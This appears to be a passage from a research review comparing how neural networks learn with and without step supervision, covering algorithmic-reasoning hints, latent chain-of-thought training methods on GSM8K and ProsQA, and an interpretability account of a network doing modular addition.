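Networks usually train on inputs of up to 16 elements and are tested on inputs of 64, so the benchmark measures out-of-distribution generalisation. Scoring is based on individual outputs, such as single pointers, so a network could score 90% on sorting and still get almost every array slightly wrong.

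### Training with and without hints

Hints were less useful than their designers had hoped. Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues compared three network designs on all 30 algorithms in *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (2022). The three designs did better when trained without hints on 22, 20 and 16 of the algorithms respectively, and their average scores were 4.7 to 9.0 points higher.

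Mahdavi and colleagues also warn that the benchmark can give high scores to networks that use shortcuts. One task is to find a graph's bridges, the links whose removal would split it. Most bridges in the test graphs belong to chains that branch off from the main body, so a network could score well by recognising chains. The training data may also fit more than one algorithm. On a graph without loops, breadth-first search and depth-first search give the same output, so the algorithm can be identified from hints but not from correct answers alone.

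Rodionov and Prokhorenkova argued that the usual comparison puts training without hints at a disadvantage. A network that predicts hints also feeds its predictions back in, which gives it an extra round of message passing at each step. They kept this pathway in the network trained without hints but didn't supervise what passed through it. They also removed information about the order of the inputs where the answer doesn't depend on it.

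The modified network beat ordinary hint supervision on 14 of 18 tasks. Four of those wins were on sorting tasks, and they amount to a single result because a network without hints learns to sort the same way whichever sorting algorithm the task is based on. If the four are counted as one, the modified network won on 11 of 15 tasks. Even the unmodified network without hints beat hint supervision on 12 of the 18, though some of the differences are smaller than the margin of error.

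| Task | With hints | No hints, standard | No hints, modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heapsort | 32.1% | 68.5% | 90.7% |
| Insertion sort | 75.3% | 77.3% | 90.7% |
| Strongly connected components | 38.5% | 57.6% | 66.4% |
| Binary search | 74.6% | 93.2% | 85.3% |
| Bellman–Ford | 96.7% | 93.3% | 95.3% |
| Floyd–Warshall | 46.5% | 40.8% | 42.2% |

The last two rows cover shortest-path algorithms. Bellman–Ford finds the shortest paths from one point, and Floyd–Warshall finds them between every pair of points. Hints helped on both, but no version did well on Floyd–Warshall.

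The sorting results also show how much the choice of algorithm matters. All four sorting tasks have the same correct answer, yet networks with hints scored 79.9% when they copied bubble sort and 32.1% when they copied heapsort, whose hints also describe a complicated tree of partly sorted numbers. Standard networks without hints ranged only from 68.5% to 81.3%, and they varied because they ran for different numbers of steps. Step labels from an overseer whose method suits the learner badly can therefore be much worse for training than no step labels.

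In *FloydNet*, Yu, Zeng and Ye (2026) repeated the comparison with larger networks of a different design. FloydNet keeps a vector for every ordered pair of nodes instead of one for every node. To update the pair (*i*, *k*), it combines the vectors for (*i*, *j*) and (*j*, *k*) across every possible middle node *j*. The Floyd–Warshall algorithm also builds routes from *i* to *k* out of routes through a middle node, but it adds the middle nodes one at a time in a fixed order. FloydNet considers them all at once and has to learn how to combine the vectors.

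| Task | FloydNet with hints | FloydNet without hints |
|---|---|---|
| Depth-first search | 100% | 75.1% |
| Longest common subsequence | 95.7% | 86.1% |
| Optimal binary search tree | 82.9% | 74.5% |
| Dijkstra's shortest paths | 97.7% | 99.4% |
| Floyd–Warshall | 64.2% | 96.2% |
| Binary search | 24.7% | 94.5% |

Yu and colleagues report that removing hints improved results on most tasks, but they count nine tasks where the version with hints ran out of memory. Where both versions ran, removing hints helped on eight tasks, hurt on six and made little difference on seven. The six include all three tasks classed as dynamic programming, the part of the benchmark that looks most like an overseer's decomposition. Floyd–Warshall, like those three, reuses stored answers to smaller problems, but hints lowered performance on it by 32 points. On that task, building the algorithm's structure into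 the network apparently helped, while supervising its ordered steps did not.

The networks with hints also had only 8 layers, while those without had 32 to 80, because predicting hints takes so much memory. Yu and colleagues therefore caution that their results don't show that hints are harmful in themselves. The memory use is still a disadvantage, because the same hardware can train a deeper network without hints.

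The networks without hints had a larger advantage on larger inputs. On random graphs of 160 points, they scored 99.3% on Dijkstra's algorithm, against 75.2% with hints, and 97.6% against 38.9% on finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point. On depth-first search, the networks with hints had a perfect score at 64 points, but at 160 they scored 26.4%, against 60.6% without hints. Networks without hints also generally did better in tests on inputs of up to 256 elements. If a network had learned an algorithm's real rule from the hints, it should have kept its advantage as the inputs grew.

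### What changes from one step to the next

To find out why hints might hurt, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova studied networks trained on insertion sort, which builds a sorted list by putting one number at a time into its place. They decoded the networks' predictions after every step on arrays of 64 numbers and compared them with the final output. The network without hints reached almost all of its final pointers within the first few steps. With hints, the pointers reached their final values more gradually, partly following the one-at-a-time order of insertion sort.

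Sorting suits a parallel method because a network can find the largest number smaller than each number in the array, for all of them at once. The network without hints also did not seem to need many steps. Its score stayed between 89.7% and 91.1% whether the number of steps grew in proportion to the length of the array or to its square. This is some of the best evidence that a network trained without step labels can find a faster method than the one in the trace. The evidence is indirect, since early answers do not show which method the network uses, and these networks ran for a fixed number of steps even if they had settled early.

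In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) found that a network can take this kind of shortcut even when it trains with hints. They trained the benchmark's official network on insertion sort with arrays of 16 numbers. The error on final answers fell quickly, but the error on hints barely moved. When they applied the output decoder to the activations at each step for 64 arrays, it produced a fully sorted array for 13 of them at step 3, 32 at step 4 and 52 at step 10. Insertion sort itself did not finish on any of these arrays before step 14.

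This is hard to reconcile with the gradual updates that Rodionov and Prokhorenkova saw. They used longer arrays and allowed up to ten times as many training steps, and either difference could matter. But both teams found only a weak connection between the hints and the answers. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova suggest that a network may treat predicting the hints as a task separate from producing the output. If so, low scores with hints do not always mean that the network is limited to a slow method. It may use part of its capacity to predict the hints and find the answer in some other way.

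### Teaching what does not matter

Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation*, developed a way to use hints without penalising the network for failing to reproduce them. Their method relies on algorithms often taking the same next step on different inputs. Bubble sort begins on the array 2, 1, 3 by swapping the 2 and the 1. It does the same on 2, 1, 5, 3, because that comparison doesn't involve the 5. But on 2, 5, 1, 3, it first compares 2 with 5 and leaves them where they are.

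The Hint-ReLIC method uses the trace to build pairs of inputs that share a next step, then trains the network to represent the relevant part of both inputs in the same way. Suppose the next step of a depth-first search makes node 2 the parent of node 4. The method adds nodes and links to the graph that leave this step unchanged. Training then pulls the vector for "2 is the parent of 4" in the original graph towards the matching vector in the enlarged graph, and pushes it away from the vectors for node 4's other possible parents. This training objective replaces the usual penalty for mispredicting the next hint.

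Hint-ReLIC beat standard training without hints on 15 of 17 tasks. It raised the score on heapsort to 95.2% and on Floyd–Warshall to 72.2%. Part of the improvement came from an extra hint that reverses each pointer, so each node also receives information about which nodes point to it. Adding this hint to ordinary hint supervision raised the heapsort score from 32.1% to 49.1%, so most of the gain on that task came from the new objective.

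The modified networks of Rodionov and Prokhorenkova are a tougher comparison because they too can learn which differences between inputs to ignore, but without using a trace. The arrays 2, 1, 3 and 20, 5, 90 have the same relative order, so any algorithm that sorts by comparing numbers treats them alike. Training the network to represent such arrays in the same way therefore does not rule out any comparison-based method. With this training added, the network scored 98.7% on sorting, higher than Hint-ReLIC did with hints from any of the four sorting algorithms. If sorting is counted as one task, Hint-ReLIC still scores higher on 10 of the 14 tasks that both teams tested, most of them graph problems.

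On sorting, the network did better the more methods its supervision allowed. It scored between 32% and 80% when it copied the hints, between 93% and 95% when it used them to learn what to ignore, and 98.7% with a rule that fits every comparison-based algorithm. The graph results also show that traces contain useful information that a network struggles to get from answers alone. In both cases, the problem seems to be less the hints than penalising the network for not reproducing them.

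### Exact imitation with discrete states

Exact imitation can also work perfectly, though it needs a different kind of network. An algorithm moves between discrete states. In breadth-first search, for example, a node has either been visited or not. An ordinary network stores that fact as continuous numbers, and small errors in these numbers can accumulate over a long run.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024) removed this source of error in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*. After every step, their network converts each node's vector into one of a fixed set of states. Each node receives a message from only one neighbour per step. The network keeps quantities such as distances separate from the states. These quantities can influence which neighbour sends the message, and the network can only copy them, add them or increase them by one.

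The researchers trained this network with ordinary hint supervision on graphs of at most 16 points. On six tasks, it got every answer right on graphs of up to 1,600 points. An older design, the Pointer Graph Network, got 98.5% of the individual nodes right in breadth-first search on the largest graphs, but got no whole graph right. When the researchers removed the conversion to fixed states, their network did no better than the older designs.

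Because the number of states is finite, the researchers could check every possible transition, much as Cai and colleagues had done, and prove the network correct for graphs of any size. This required training with hints. When they trained the discrete network to do breadth-first search from answers alone, it never reached a perfect score, even on validation data. The best versions seemed to use their states to count a node's distance from the start, and they failed once the distance exceeded the number of states.

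Mylonas and Spyropoulos applied the same idea to insertion sort. Their network arranges the numbers in a chain and gives each position one of six roles, such as "left number in the current comparison". After training on arrays of 16 numbers, it sorted every test array of 64 or 128 numbers.

Such a network also takes as many steps as the algorithm it copies. Insertion sort makes more than 4,000 swaps on a random array of 128 numbers, and this network performs them one at a time. The 2023 network without hints would run for 128 steps on an array of that length and would probably have most of its answer after the first few. Each of its steps requires more computation, because every number exchanges messages with every other, but a graphics chip can do much of that computation in parallel.

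The faster network is also less reliable, since even its best version got more than 1% of the pointers wrong on arrays of 64 numbers. In these experiments, exact step supervision gave much better generalisation and held the learner to the original method. That learner could not have switched to the parallel method even if training had rewarded speed, because its numbers can move only one place per step.

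### Program traces and human transcripts

Whether these results would carry over to amplification depends partly on how much an overseer's transcripts resemble program traces. A program's trace is always correct, and the discrete networks receive the true state at every step during training, so they learn only from correct transitions. In amplification, the sub-answers come from the learner and may be wrong. A network that imitates its training data exactly will also reproduce any systematic errors in the data, and a proof that it matches the overseer's procedure doesn't show that the procedure is correct.

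Completeness can matter just as much. Mylonas and Spyropoulos first supervised only the roles and values at each position, expecting the network to learn when a number had reached its place. The network had the information it needed for this, but it sorted no arrays correctly, even at the length it had trained on. Adding a label at each step for whether the current insertion had finished raised accuracy from 0% to 100%. People writing down how they sort a list might easily leave out that information because it seems obvious.

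Program traces also take little effort to produce once someone has designed them. Mylonas and Spyropoulos generated 32 new ones for every training update, which no human overseer could do. This difference in quantity may be the least serious one, though, since Cai and colleagues needed only four traces for quicksort. Designing a useful trace is harder. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova point out that a network should be able to predict each hint from the one before in a single round of message passing, so the best hints depend on the network. A person splits a question in whatever way makes it easier to answer, but that split may not make the question easier for the learner.

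Running a program takes little computation, which also helps networks that train without hints, because they can receive any number of correct answers. On one string-matching task, FloydNet scored 27% without hints when it trained on the benchmark's fixed dataset and 99% when it received newly generated examples throughout training. An amplified overseer's answers are noisier and take more computation to produce, so training on answers alone may work less well with an overseer than with known algorithms.

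## Experiments that remove or compress written reasoning steps

The learner in amplification has to answer in one call, but a language model trained on written steps still writes them when it is used. To remove this difference, several groups have trained a model to write out its steps, then deleted the steps or compressed them into a few activation vectors, and measured how much accuracy the model keeps.

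Most of these experiments use GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with about 1,300 test questions. The models train on an enlarged version of about 385,000 problems, whose solutions are short lists of calculations. Many of the models are GPT-2, a 2019 model with about 120 million parameters, so its results need to be checked on larger models.

### Two ways to take the steps away

Two methods from 2024 established the approach of gradually removing written reasoning steps during training. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) introduced stepwise internalisation, which deletes the steps token by token from the left until only the answer remains. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which replaces one whole step per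 training stage with latent vectors. For word problems, it used two vectors per step.

Suppose a school buys 5 boxes of 12 pens, keeps 4 pens for the office and shares the rest equally among 8 classes. The model reads the problem and has to produce the following, where each dot is a latent vector:

| Stage | Stepwise internalisation | Coconut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5×12=60, 60−4=56, 56÷8=7, answer 7 | 5×12=60, 60−4=56, 56÷8=7, answer 7 |
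| 1 | 60−4=56, 56÷8=7, answer 7 | ● ● 60−4=56, 56÷8=7, answer 7 |
| 2 | 56÷8=7, answer 7 | ● ● ● ● 56÷8=7, answer 7 |
| 3 | answer 7 | ● ● ● ● ● ● answer 7 |

At stage 1 the model has to write "60−4=56" without having written 60 first, so it must work out 5 × 12 internally. By stage 3 it does all the arithmetic that way. (Stepwise internalisation also passes through stages with half a step left, which the table omits.)

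A latent vector in Coconut is the network's last layer of activations at one position. Instead of turning it into a word, the model feeds it back in as the next input. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a theoretical treatment, gives the training loss at stage k as

$$\mathcal{L}^{(k)} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(S_{k+1},\ldots,S_M \mid h_k,\, x)\big],$$

where x is the question, S₁ to S_M are the written steps and h_k is the latent state that replaces the first k of them. Nothing in this loss asks h_k to encode the deleted steps. It only has to help predict the text that is left. Storing the number 60 is one way to do that, but any other way is equally good.

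With stepwise internalisation, GPT-2 learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy without writing any steps, and it answered 11 times as fast as the version that wrote them out. GPT-2 trained on answers alone scored 29% on four-digit numbers and 0% on nine-digit ones. The written working for nine digits takes 246 tokens and the network has only 12 layers, so it can hardly be carrying out those steps one after another and must do much of the work in parallel. Bai and colleagues found their running sum by looking inside a model trained this way.

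The choice of decomposition mattered less here than it did for sorting networks. When Deng, Choi and Shieber rearranged the written steps to merge partial products in a binary tree, accuracy on nine-digit multiplication was 95%. GPT-2 could not fully internalise the steps for eleven digits with either arrangement.

Word problems were harder. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K.

| Model | Answers only | Steps internalised | Steps written |
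|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13% | 30% | 41% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 17% | 35% | 44% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | 31% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 51% | 68% |

GPT-2 Small kept about 60% of the gain from writing out its reasoning steps after those steps were removed. Two larger models kept less of it, 43% for Mistral and under 10% for Phi-3.

The procedure is also fragile. Deleting 16 tokens per pass through the data instead of 8 made training fail on seven-digit multiplication. Deleting from the right worked much worse than deleting from the left, perhaps because later steps depend on earlier ones and the model has few positions left to compute them in. Of two nine-digit runs that differed only in their random seed, one never learned the task.

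With GPT-2, Coconut scored 34.1% on word problems, against 30.0% for stepwise internalisation. Hao and colleagues also ran controls on GSM8K and on ProsQA, a puzzle they devised about made-up categories ("every yumpus is a rempus"). To solve it, a model must find which of many branching chains of categories leads to the right conclusion.

| Training of GPT-2 | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9% | 77.5% |
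| Answers only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Answers only, with filler tokens | 16.4% | 75.9% |
| Answers only, with latent vectors | 14.4% | 76.1% |
| Steps deleted in stages, nothing in their place | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Steps deleted in stages, filler tokens in their place | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Steps deleted in stages, latent vectors in their place | 34.1% | 97.0% |

The most informative comparison for amplification is between a model trained on answers only and a model trained with written steps that were deleted in stages, with nothing put in their place. Both models answer directly and use the same computation at test time, but the model that saw the steps earlier in training scores 95.5% on ProsQA, while the answers-only model scores 76.7%. The steps improved the training signal even though the finished model did not have to reproduce them.

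That model also beats the one that writes its steps. Hao and colleagues attribute the result to search. A model that writes its steps commits to one branch early, and when it reaches a dead end it tends to invent a link. Latent vectors can keep several branches open. In one puzzle, when the researchers made Coconut switch to writing after one latent step, it gave its top next category a probability of only 0.33. After two latent steps, it gave 0.87 to a category on a different branch. The training chains showed only correct paths, so if this is search, the model learned it without being shown examples of it. But deleting the steps without replacing them works almost as well, so the latent vectors can't account for most of the gain. Most of it may come from not having to commit to a path in writing.

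### Direct answers and filler tokens

The simplest option, used in the original amplification design, is to train only on the slow process's answers, so no one has to label the student's internal steps. Ping Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed a version for language models, which Hao and colleagues describe as distilling a latent reasoner from data generated by complex reasoning algorithms.

On word problems, training only on a teacher's final answers can't do much better than training on correct answers, because a reliable teacher's answers are the correct answers. Results for answer-only training therefore give a rough ceiling for this method. In tests by Wei and colleagues, an eight-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 39.5% on GSM8K when trained on answers alone and 71.7% when trained on written steps.

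Training on a mix of full-reasoning and answer-only responses is more promising. In *NaturalThoughts* (2025), a student trained only on a teacher's full reasoning scored 37.6% and wrote an average of 8,740 tokens per response. It still wrote 5,134 when told not to think. A student trained with only the teacher's final answer in 60% of the responses could switch modes, writing 847 tokens in direct mode and 9,155 in thinking mode. Its accuracy in thinking mode was 36.7%, less than one percentage point below the first student's. This accuracy doesn't measure how much of the teacher's reasoning the direct answers retain, because the student still writes out its reasoning in thinking mode.

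Filler tokens are meaningless symbols, such as a row of dots, placed between the question and the answer. They give the network more positions to compute in without specifying what to compute. According to Hao and colleagues, Pfau and colleagues (2024) found that filler tokens work well on highly parallelisable problems. Hao and colleagues doubt that the method extends to more general reasoning. A dot is the same for every question, so it cannot carry a result forward as the next input, as a written "60" or a latent vector can.

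In the controls above, filler tokens helped only with step supervision. They did not change GSM8K accuracy when the model was trained on answers alone. When training deleted the written steps in stages, filler tokens added 2.5 points over replacing the deleted steps with nothing, while latent vectors added 12.5.

### Why latent steps fail when only the answer supervises them

Latent vectors give the network somewhere to store results, so it is more surprising that they fail under answer-only training. In *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026) took a GPT-2 model that had already learned to write full solutions, gave it six latent vectors between question and answer, and trained it on answers alone. It scored 18.3% on GSM8K, compared with 18.7% for a model with no steps of any kind and 43.1% for one that wrote its steps.

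A larger model did not help. LLaMA with one billion parameters scored 33.8% with latent vectors, 33.0% without them and 60.2% with written steps. On ProntoQA, a test of multi-step logical deduction, GPT-2 scored 78.6% both with and without the vectors. These results are expected under the theory of Li, Li and colleagues, since unsupervised latent steps leave the answer depending jointly on many earlier values.

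To find the cause, Chen and colleagues measured how strongly the error on the answer pulls on each latent vector L_t during training:

$$G(t) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}}{\partial L_t} \right\rVert_2 .$$

The gradient was concentrated on the first of the six vectors, and the other five received little. Error on held-out problems fell while the early vectors were still getting a strong signal, then levelled off and rose again. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model takes a shortcut, relying on the first position or two and not using the rest. The gradients alone don't establish this, because the first vector feeds into the other five and can affect the answer by more routes, so some imbalance is natural. The accuracy figures make the conclusion more believable, because six extra rounds of computation produced no gain.

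The other symptom was that the latent activations drifted during training. Chen and colleagues projected the average activations onto their main directions of variation and found that they moved away from the region containing the embeddings of the written steps, which are the vectors that represent those steps' tokens at the network's input. Only a distant answer constrained the latent vectors, so nothing kept them in a part of the space that the pretrained network can interpret.

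However, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, found that last-layer activations and token embeddings occupy clearly separate regions even in an ordinary LLaMA model. Coconut feeds those activations back in as inputs, so its inputs differ from token embeddings from the start. The drift in Chen and colleagues' plots is consistent with a failure to learn useful steps, but by itself it is weak evidence of one.

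Replacing the written steps with latent vectors in stages, as Coconut does, raised accuracy from 18.3% to 31.2%. In a control that added latent vectors in stages but left out the remaining written steps, accuracy stayed at 18.7%, so the gradual schedule does not explain the gain. The written steps help because each new latent vector sits just before a step it has to help predict, so the error signal travels only a short distance.

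An optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes, keeps running averages of past gradients, which are out of date as soon as a new latent vector appears. Resetting these averages at each stage gave 31.2%, compared with 24.7% without resetting, so this detail mattered almost as much as some of the methods under comparison.

### Rebuilding a step or matching its encoding

Predicting the next written step still leaves open what a latent vector contains. Chen and colleagues compared two ways of tying it to the step it replaces. Matching pulls the vector L_t towards a fixed encoding of the written step S_t, in this case the average ē of its token embeddings. Rebuilding, the approach of SIM-CoT, asks only that a decoder D be able to reproduce the step from the vector:

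$$\text{matching: } \lVert L_t - \bar{e}(S_t)\rVert^2 \qquad\qquad \text{rebuilding: } -\log D(S_t \mid L_t).$$

The results on GSM8K, with one vector per step in the staged runs, were:

| Extra demand on the latent vectors | Answer-only training | Staged replacement of written steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 31.2% |
| Match the step's average embedding | 13.1% | 23.2% |
| Let a decoder rebuild the step | 18.2% | 34.9% |

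With two vectors per step, rebuilding reached 39.1%, within four points of written steps.

Matching does harm because it gives each step a single correct vector, an average that loses the order of the symbols. The steps "60−4=56" and "60−56=4" contain the same symbols, so they have the same average, and a vector that matches it perfectly doesn't show whether the result was 56 or 4. Rebuilding rules out that vector because it could not be decoded reliably into the right step. It allows any other vector from which the step can be recovered, including one that also holds information the written step omits.

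Chen and colleagues tested the encoding by replacing the latent vectors with exact averages of the correct steps. The last step contains the answer, so a model that could read the steps as text would only have to copy a number. Given the averages, the model scored 41.2%, slightly worse than a model that has to work out and write every step itself, so averaging clearly loses a lot of information. But the model trained with the matching loss scored only 23.2%, so most of its shortfall against the model that writes its steps comes from failing to reproduce the averages. Chen and colleagues attribute this failure to squared distance, which can be small overall even when the vector is wrong in the directions that matter.

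Matching sometimes works, and this experiment tested it with a particularly crude encoding. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), the forerunner of stepwise internalisation, matched a richer target, the activations of a teacher that had read the written steps. It reached 97% on four-digit multiplication but only 10% on five-digit, where stepwise internalisation reached 95%. The contrast between matching and rebuilding has been tested in this form only on GPT-2 and GSM8K.

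Rebuilding did not help answer-only training, even though the decoder's training covers every written step. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model stores enough information for the decoder to rebuild the steps but does not use it when answering. Their measurements suggest a simpler explanation, that the model may never have learned to compute the steps. After training, they froze each model's latent vectors and trained a new probe to recover the written steps from them. With a small two-layer probe, the error was 1.86 for answer-only training and 1.81 when rebuilding was added, so the steps were scarcely easier to recover. The error was 1.76 for staged replacement alone and 1.31 for staged replacement with rebuilding. In other tasks and networks, a readout loss can work without staging. It was enough for the multiplication network of Bai and colleagues, and it helped in the looped network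 of Fan and colleagues.

Chen and colleagues take the probe results as evidence that accuracy is strictly bounded by how much of the written reasoning the latent vectors preserve, but one of their own models is a counterexample. The model trained by staged replacement with matching had the worst probe error, 2.19, yet its 23.2% accuracy was higher than any answer-only model's. It presumably did some of the reasoning elsewhere in the network, as GPT-2 must have done when Hao and colleagues deleted its written steps without replacing them.

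The probe also detects only the reference steps. If a model solved the pen problem another way, say by sharing out the pens box by box, the probe would find little sign of "60−4=56" and the model would score badly even if its answers were correct. So the study is good evidence that the overseer's steps help a model learn to reason in latent vectors, but it provides little evidence on whether different steps would work better. When Chen and colleagues replaced every written token with its own latent vector, accuracy approached that of written steps but did not exceed it. They suspect that a model trained to imitate the steps cannot surpass them.

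### From loose to exact ties

Other groups have varied how strictly they tie latent vectors to written reasoning steps. Coconut has the loosest tie, and Wei and colleagues found that it becomes unstable as latent vectors are added. Going from one to four vectors generally raised accuracy, but adding a fifth could reduce it to 12.5%. In the failed models, the vectors had become nearly identical. They still encoded numbers but no longer encoded operators, so a decoder could recover a 60 and a 4 but not whether to add or subtract them.

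SIM-CoT addresses this problem by tying each latent vector to one written reasoning step. Adding it to Coconut on GPT-2 raised accuracy from 36.6% to 44.8%, and the method stayed stable with 8 or 16 latent tokens.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that one vector per step is too rigid. In their training data, 99% of solutions have fewer than six steps, so a model with six latent vectors usually has some with no step to encode. In SIM-CoT, the last three vectors had an average similarity of 0.81, compared with 0.59 for the first three, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

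Their alternative introduces a set of learned reference vectors, called prototypes. The same model both writes out the solution and solves the problem latently. Each written token and each latent vector receives a score for how closely it resembles each prototype, and training makes the two sets of scores predict each other. One latent vector can then cover several written steps, and several vectors can share one. To keep them roughly in order, the method subtracts a penalty from each match,

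$$\alpha\,(u - v)^2,$$

where u and v are the relative positions of the token and the latent vector, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The weight α falls to zero during training. An intermediate starting weight worked best, and a very strong one lowered accuracy. Removing the penalty altogether cost GPT-2 only 0.8 points on average, while removing the prototypes cost 3.5. A small amount of imposed order seems to help, provided that the model can later depart from it.

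Latent-SFT, from Deng, Pang and colleagues, restricts the form of the latent vectors as well as their content by requiring each to be a weighted mixture of token embeddings. This keeps the vectors in the region the network can already process. An encoder is first trained to compress every two or four written tokens into one such mixture, so that the rest of the solution can be predicted without the earlier text. The language model then learns to produce the same mixtures, with random noise added to the targets so that it doesn't memorise them. This method also trains by matching, but its target is an encoding trained to keep what later steps need. Using raw activations instead of mixtures cut accuracy on GSM8K from 52.4% to 41.1%.

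The mixtures may also represent solutions besides the one they came from. Deng, Pang and colleagues wrote alternative solutions to the same problems and found that the latent steps spread their support over three or four of them on average. However, different solutions to a problem often share numbers, so this suggests parallel reasoning but doesn't prove it.

Of these methods, *SuperThoughts* (Xiong, Garg and colleagues, 2026) stays closest to the written reasoning. It fuses each pair of written tokens into one vector, and the model then predicts each of the next two tokens. Every written token still has its own label, so no step disappears and anyone can read the reasoning. The method only halves the number of passes through the main network. Used alone, it lowered accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks by 15 to 21 points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and by 6 to 12 points for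 one with seven billion. Some pairs of tokens are evidently too hard to predict together, so the finished system goes back to one token at a time whenever its confidence in the second token falls below a threshold such as 99.99%. This system recovers nearly all the accuracy and still shortens the chain by 20–30%. The time saved is somewhat smaller. For the larger model, a chain 33% shorter took 26% less time.

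*System-1.5 Reasoning* (2025) also spends less computation on easy steps by skipping trivial ones and letting unimportant tokens leave the network at an early layer. It reports using 91% fewer tokens than written chains, with comparable accuracy.

### Whether any of them beat written chains

Each study trained its own model to write out the steps, which gives a direct comparison. All rows except the last show accuracy on GSM8K. The last uses MATH-500, a harder set of competition problems.

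| Method and model | Latent accuracy | Written accuracy | Latent length (tokens) | Written length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 34.1% | 42.9% | 8 | 25 |
| SIM-CoT, GPT-2 | 44.8% | 42.7% | 12 | 28 |
| SIM-CoT, LLaMA 8B | 64.1% | 71.7% | 7 | 27 |
| Prototypes, GPT-2 | 44.4% | 42.5% | 12 | 31 |
| Prototypes, LLaMA 3B | 63.5% | 71.3% | 13 | 33 |
| Latent-SFT, LLaMA 1B | 52.4% | 49.4% | 13 | 70 |
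| SuperThoughts with fallback, Qwen 7B | 80.8% | 83.0% | 357 | 539 |

All of these methods use shorter reasoning than written chains, and a few are also more accurate. A method's strictness does not predict whether it will be more accurate. Coconut is the loosest and the least accurate, but SIM-CoT and the looser prototype method are about equally accurate on GPT-2.

The GPT-2 wins are plausible but small. The baseline is solid, since four studies put GPT-2's accuracy with written steps between 42.5% and 43.1%, but with about 1,300 test questions a two-point difference could easily be chance. On larger models, both methods fall well behind written steps. Wei and colleagues did find SIM-CoT slightly ahead on three other sets of word problems that it had not trained on, by 65.2% to 62.6% with the eight-billion-parameter model and 62.8% to 62.1% with the three-billion one. But when Li, Chen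 and colleagues repeated the three-billion comparison, written steps scored 66.2% and SIM-CoT scored 61.0%.

Latent-SFT's lead over written reasoning steps depends on a weak baseline. The paper's LLaMA 1B model scored 49.4% with written steps, while three other studies got between 58.4% and 63.0% with written steps from a model of the same size. Latent-SFT scored 52.4%, below all three of those results, and Li, Chen and colleagues got only 48.8% when they ran the method themselves.

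Deng, Pang and colleagues also report that latent reasoning beat written reasoning on much harder problems with a seven-billion-parameter model, scoring 79.8% against 73.8% on MATH-500 and 19.2% against 17.7% on AIME 2024, a high-school competition. To keep the comparison fair, they capped all reasoning at about 4,000 tokens. Written solutions to the AIME problems averaged 4,016 tokens, so many probably hit the cap before finishing, while latent solutions averaged 1,484. Latent reasoning therefore has a real advantage under a fixed token budget, but these results don't show that it is more accurate when both methods can finish.

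Without such a cap, written reasoning does better on hard problems. Li, Chen and colleagues trained two models on competition mathematics, where written solutions ran to 120 or 130 tokens and latent ones to 15 or 18. The prototype method scored 11.0% on LLaMA 3B, compared with 21.0% for written reasoning, and 19.6% on Qwen3 4B, compared with 38.6%. The researchers could not test SIM-CoT because free-form solutions are not divided into steps that it could assign to its vectors.

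The clearest win over written steps is still Coconut's on ProsQA, where it scored 97.0% against 77.5% and used under a third of the tokens. Chen and colleagues found a similar gap on ProntoQA, with 97.4% for staged latent training and 80.8% for written steps, but Hao and colleagues had already reached 98.8% on that test using GPT-2 with written steps. Unlike those in the arithmetic tests, ProsQA's written chains show the right path without showing how to find it.

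## What trained networks compute inside, compared with the steps they were taught

Two networks can give the same answers by different methods, so accuracy cannot show whether a learner has copied its overseer's method. A probe can show that a sub-answer is present in the network's activations, but not whether the network uses it. To learn that, researchers have to delete part of the activations (ablation) or swap in activations from a run on a different question (activation patching), and see how the answer changes.

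### A method that no label described

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) give one of the most complete accounts of a network's own method. They trained a one-layer Transformer on modular addition, where it had to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and supervised only the answer. The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles, whereas a person would add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more.

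A clock face, with 12 in place of 113, is small enough to follow by hand. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 4 is at x = 120° and 11 is at y = 330°. The network stores sines and cosines, which it combines with two identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y, \qquad \sin(x+y) = \sin x\cos y + \cos x\sin y.$$

Here the cosine is (−0.5)(0.866) − (0.866)(−0.5) = 0 and the sine is (0.866)(0.866) + (−0.5)(−0.5) = 1. These values give an angle of 90°, or 3 o'clock, which matches the remainder when 4 + 11 = 15 is divided by 12. The calculation doesn't need to subtract 12, because an angle starts again from 0° after a full turn.

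To choose an answer, the network scores every candidate by the cosine of the angle between it and x + y. On the clock, the right answer, 3, scores 1, while 2 and 4 score 0.87. With 113 numbers around a single circle, the right answer's neighbours would score 0.998, leaving little margin. The trained network uses five circles, and adding 1 to a number moves it 14 notches on the first, then 35, 41, 42 and 52 on the others. If the five scores have equal weight, the right answer totals 5 and the number after it about −2.

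Nanda and colleagues found the circles by breaking the network's weights and activations down into waves. They then tested their account by ablation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the error much larger, while removing everything except those five made the error 70% smaller. They also replaced 433 of the network's 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines, which raised the error by 3% and left accuracy unchanged.

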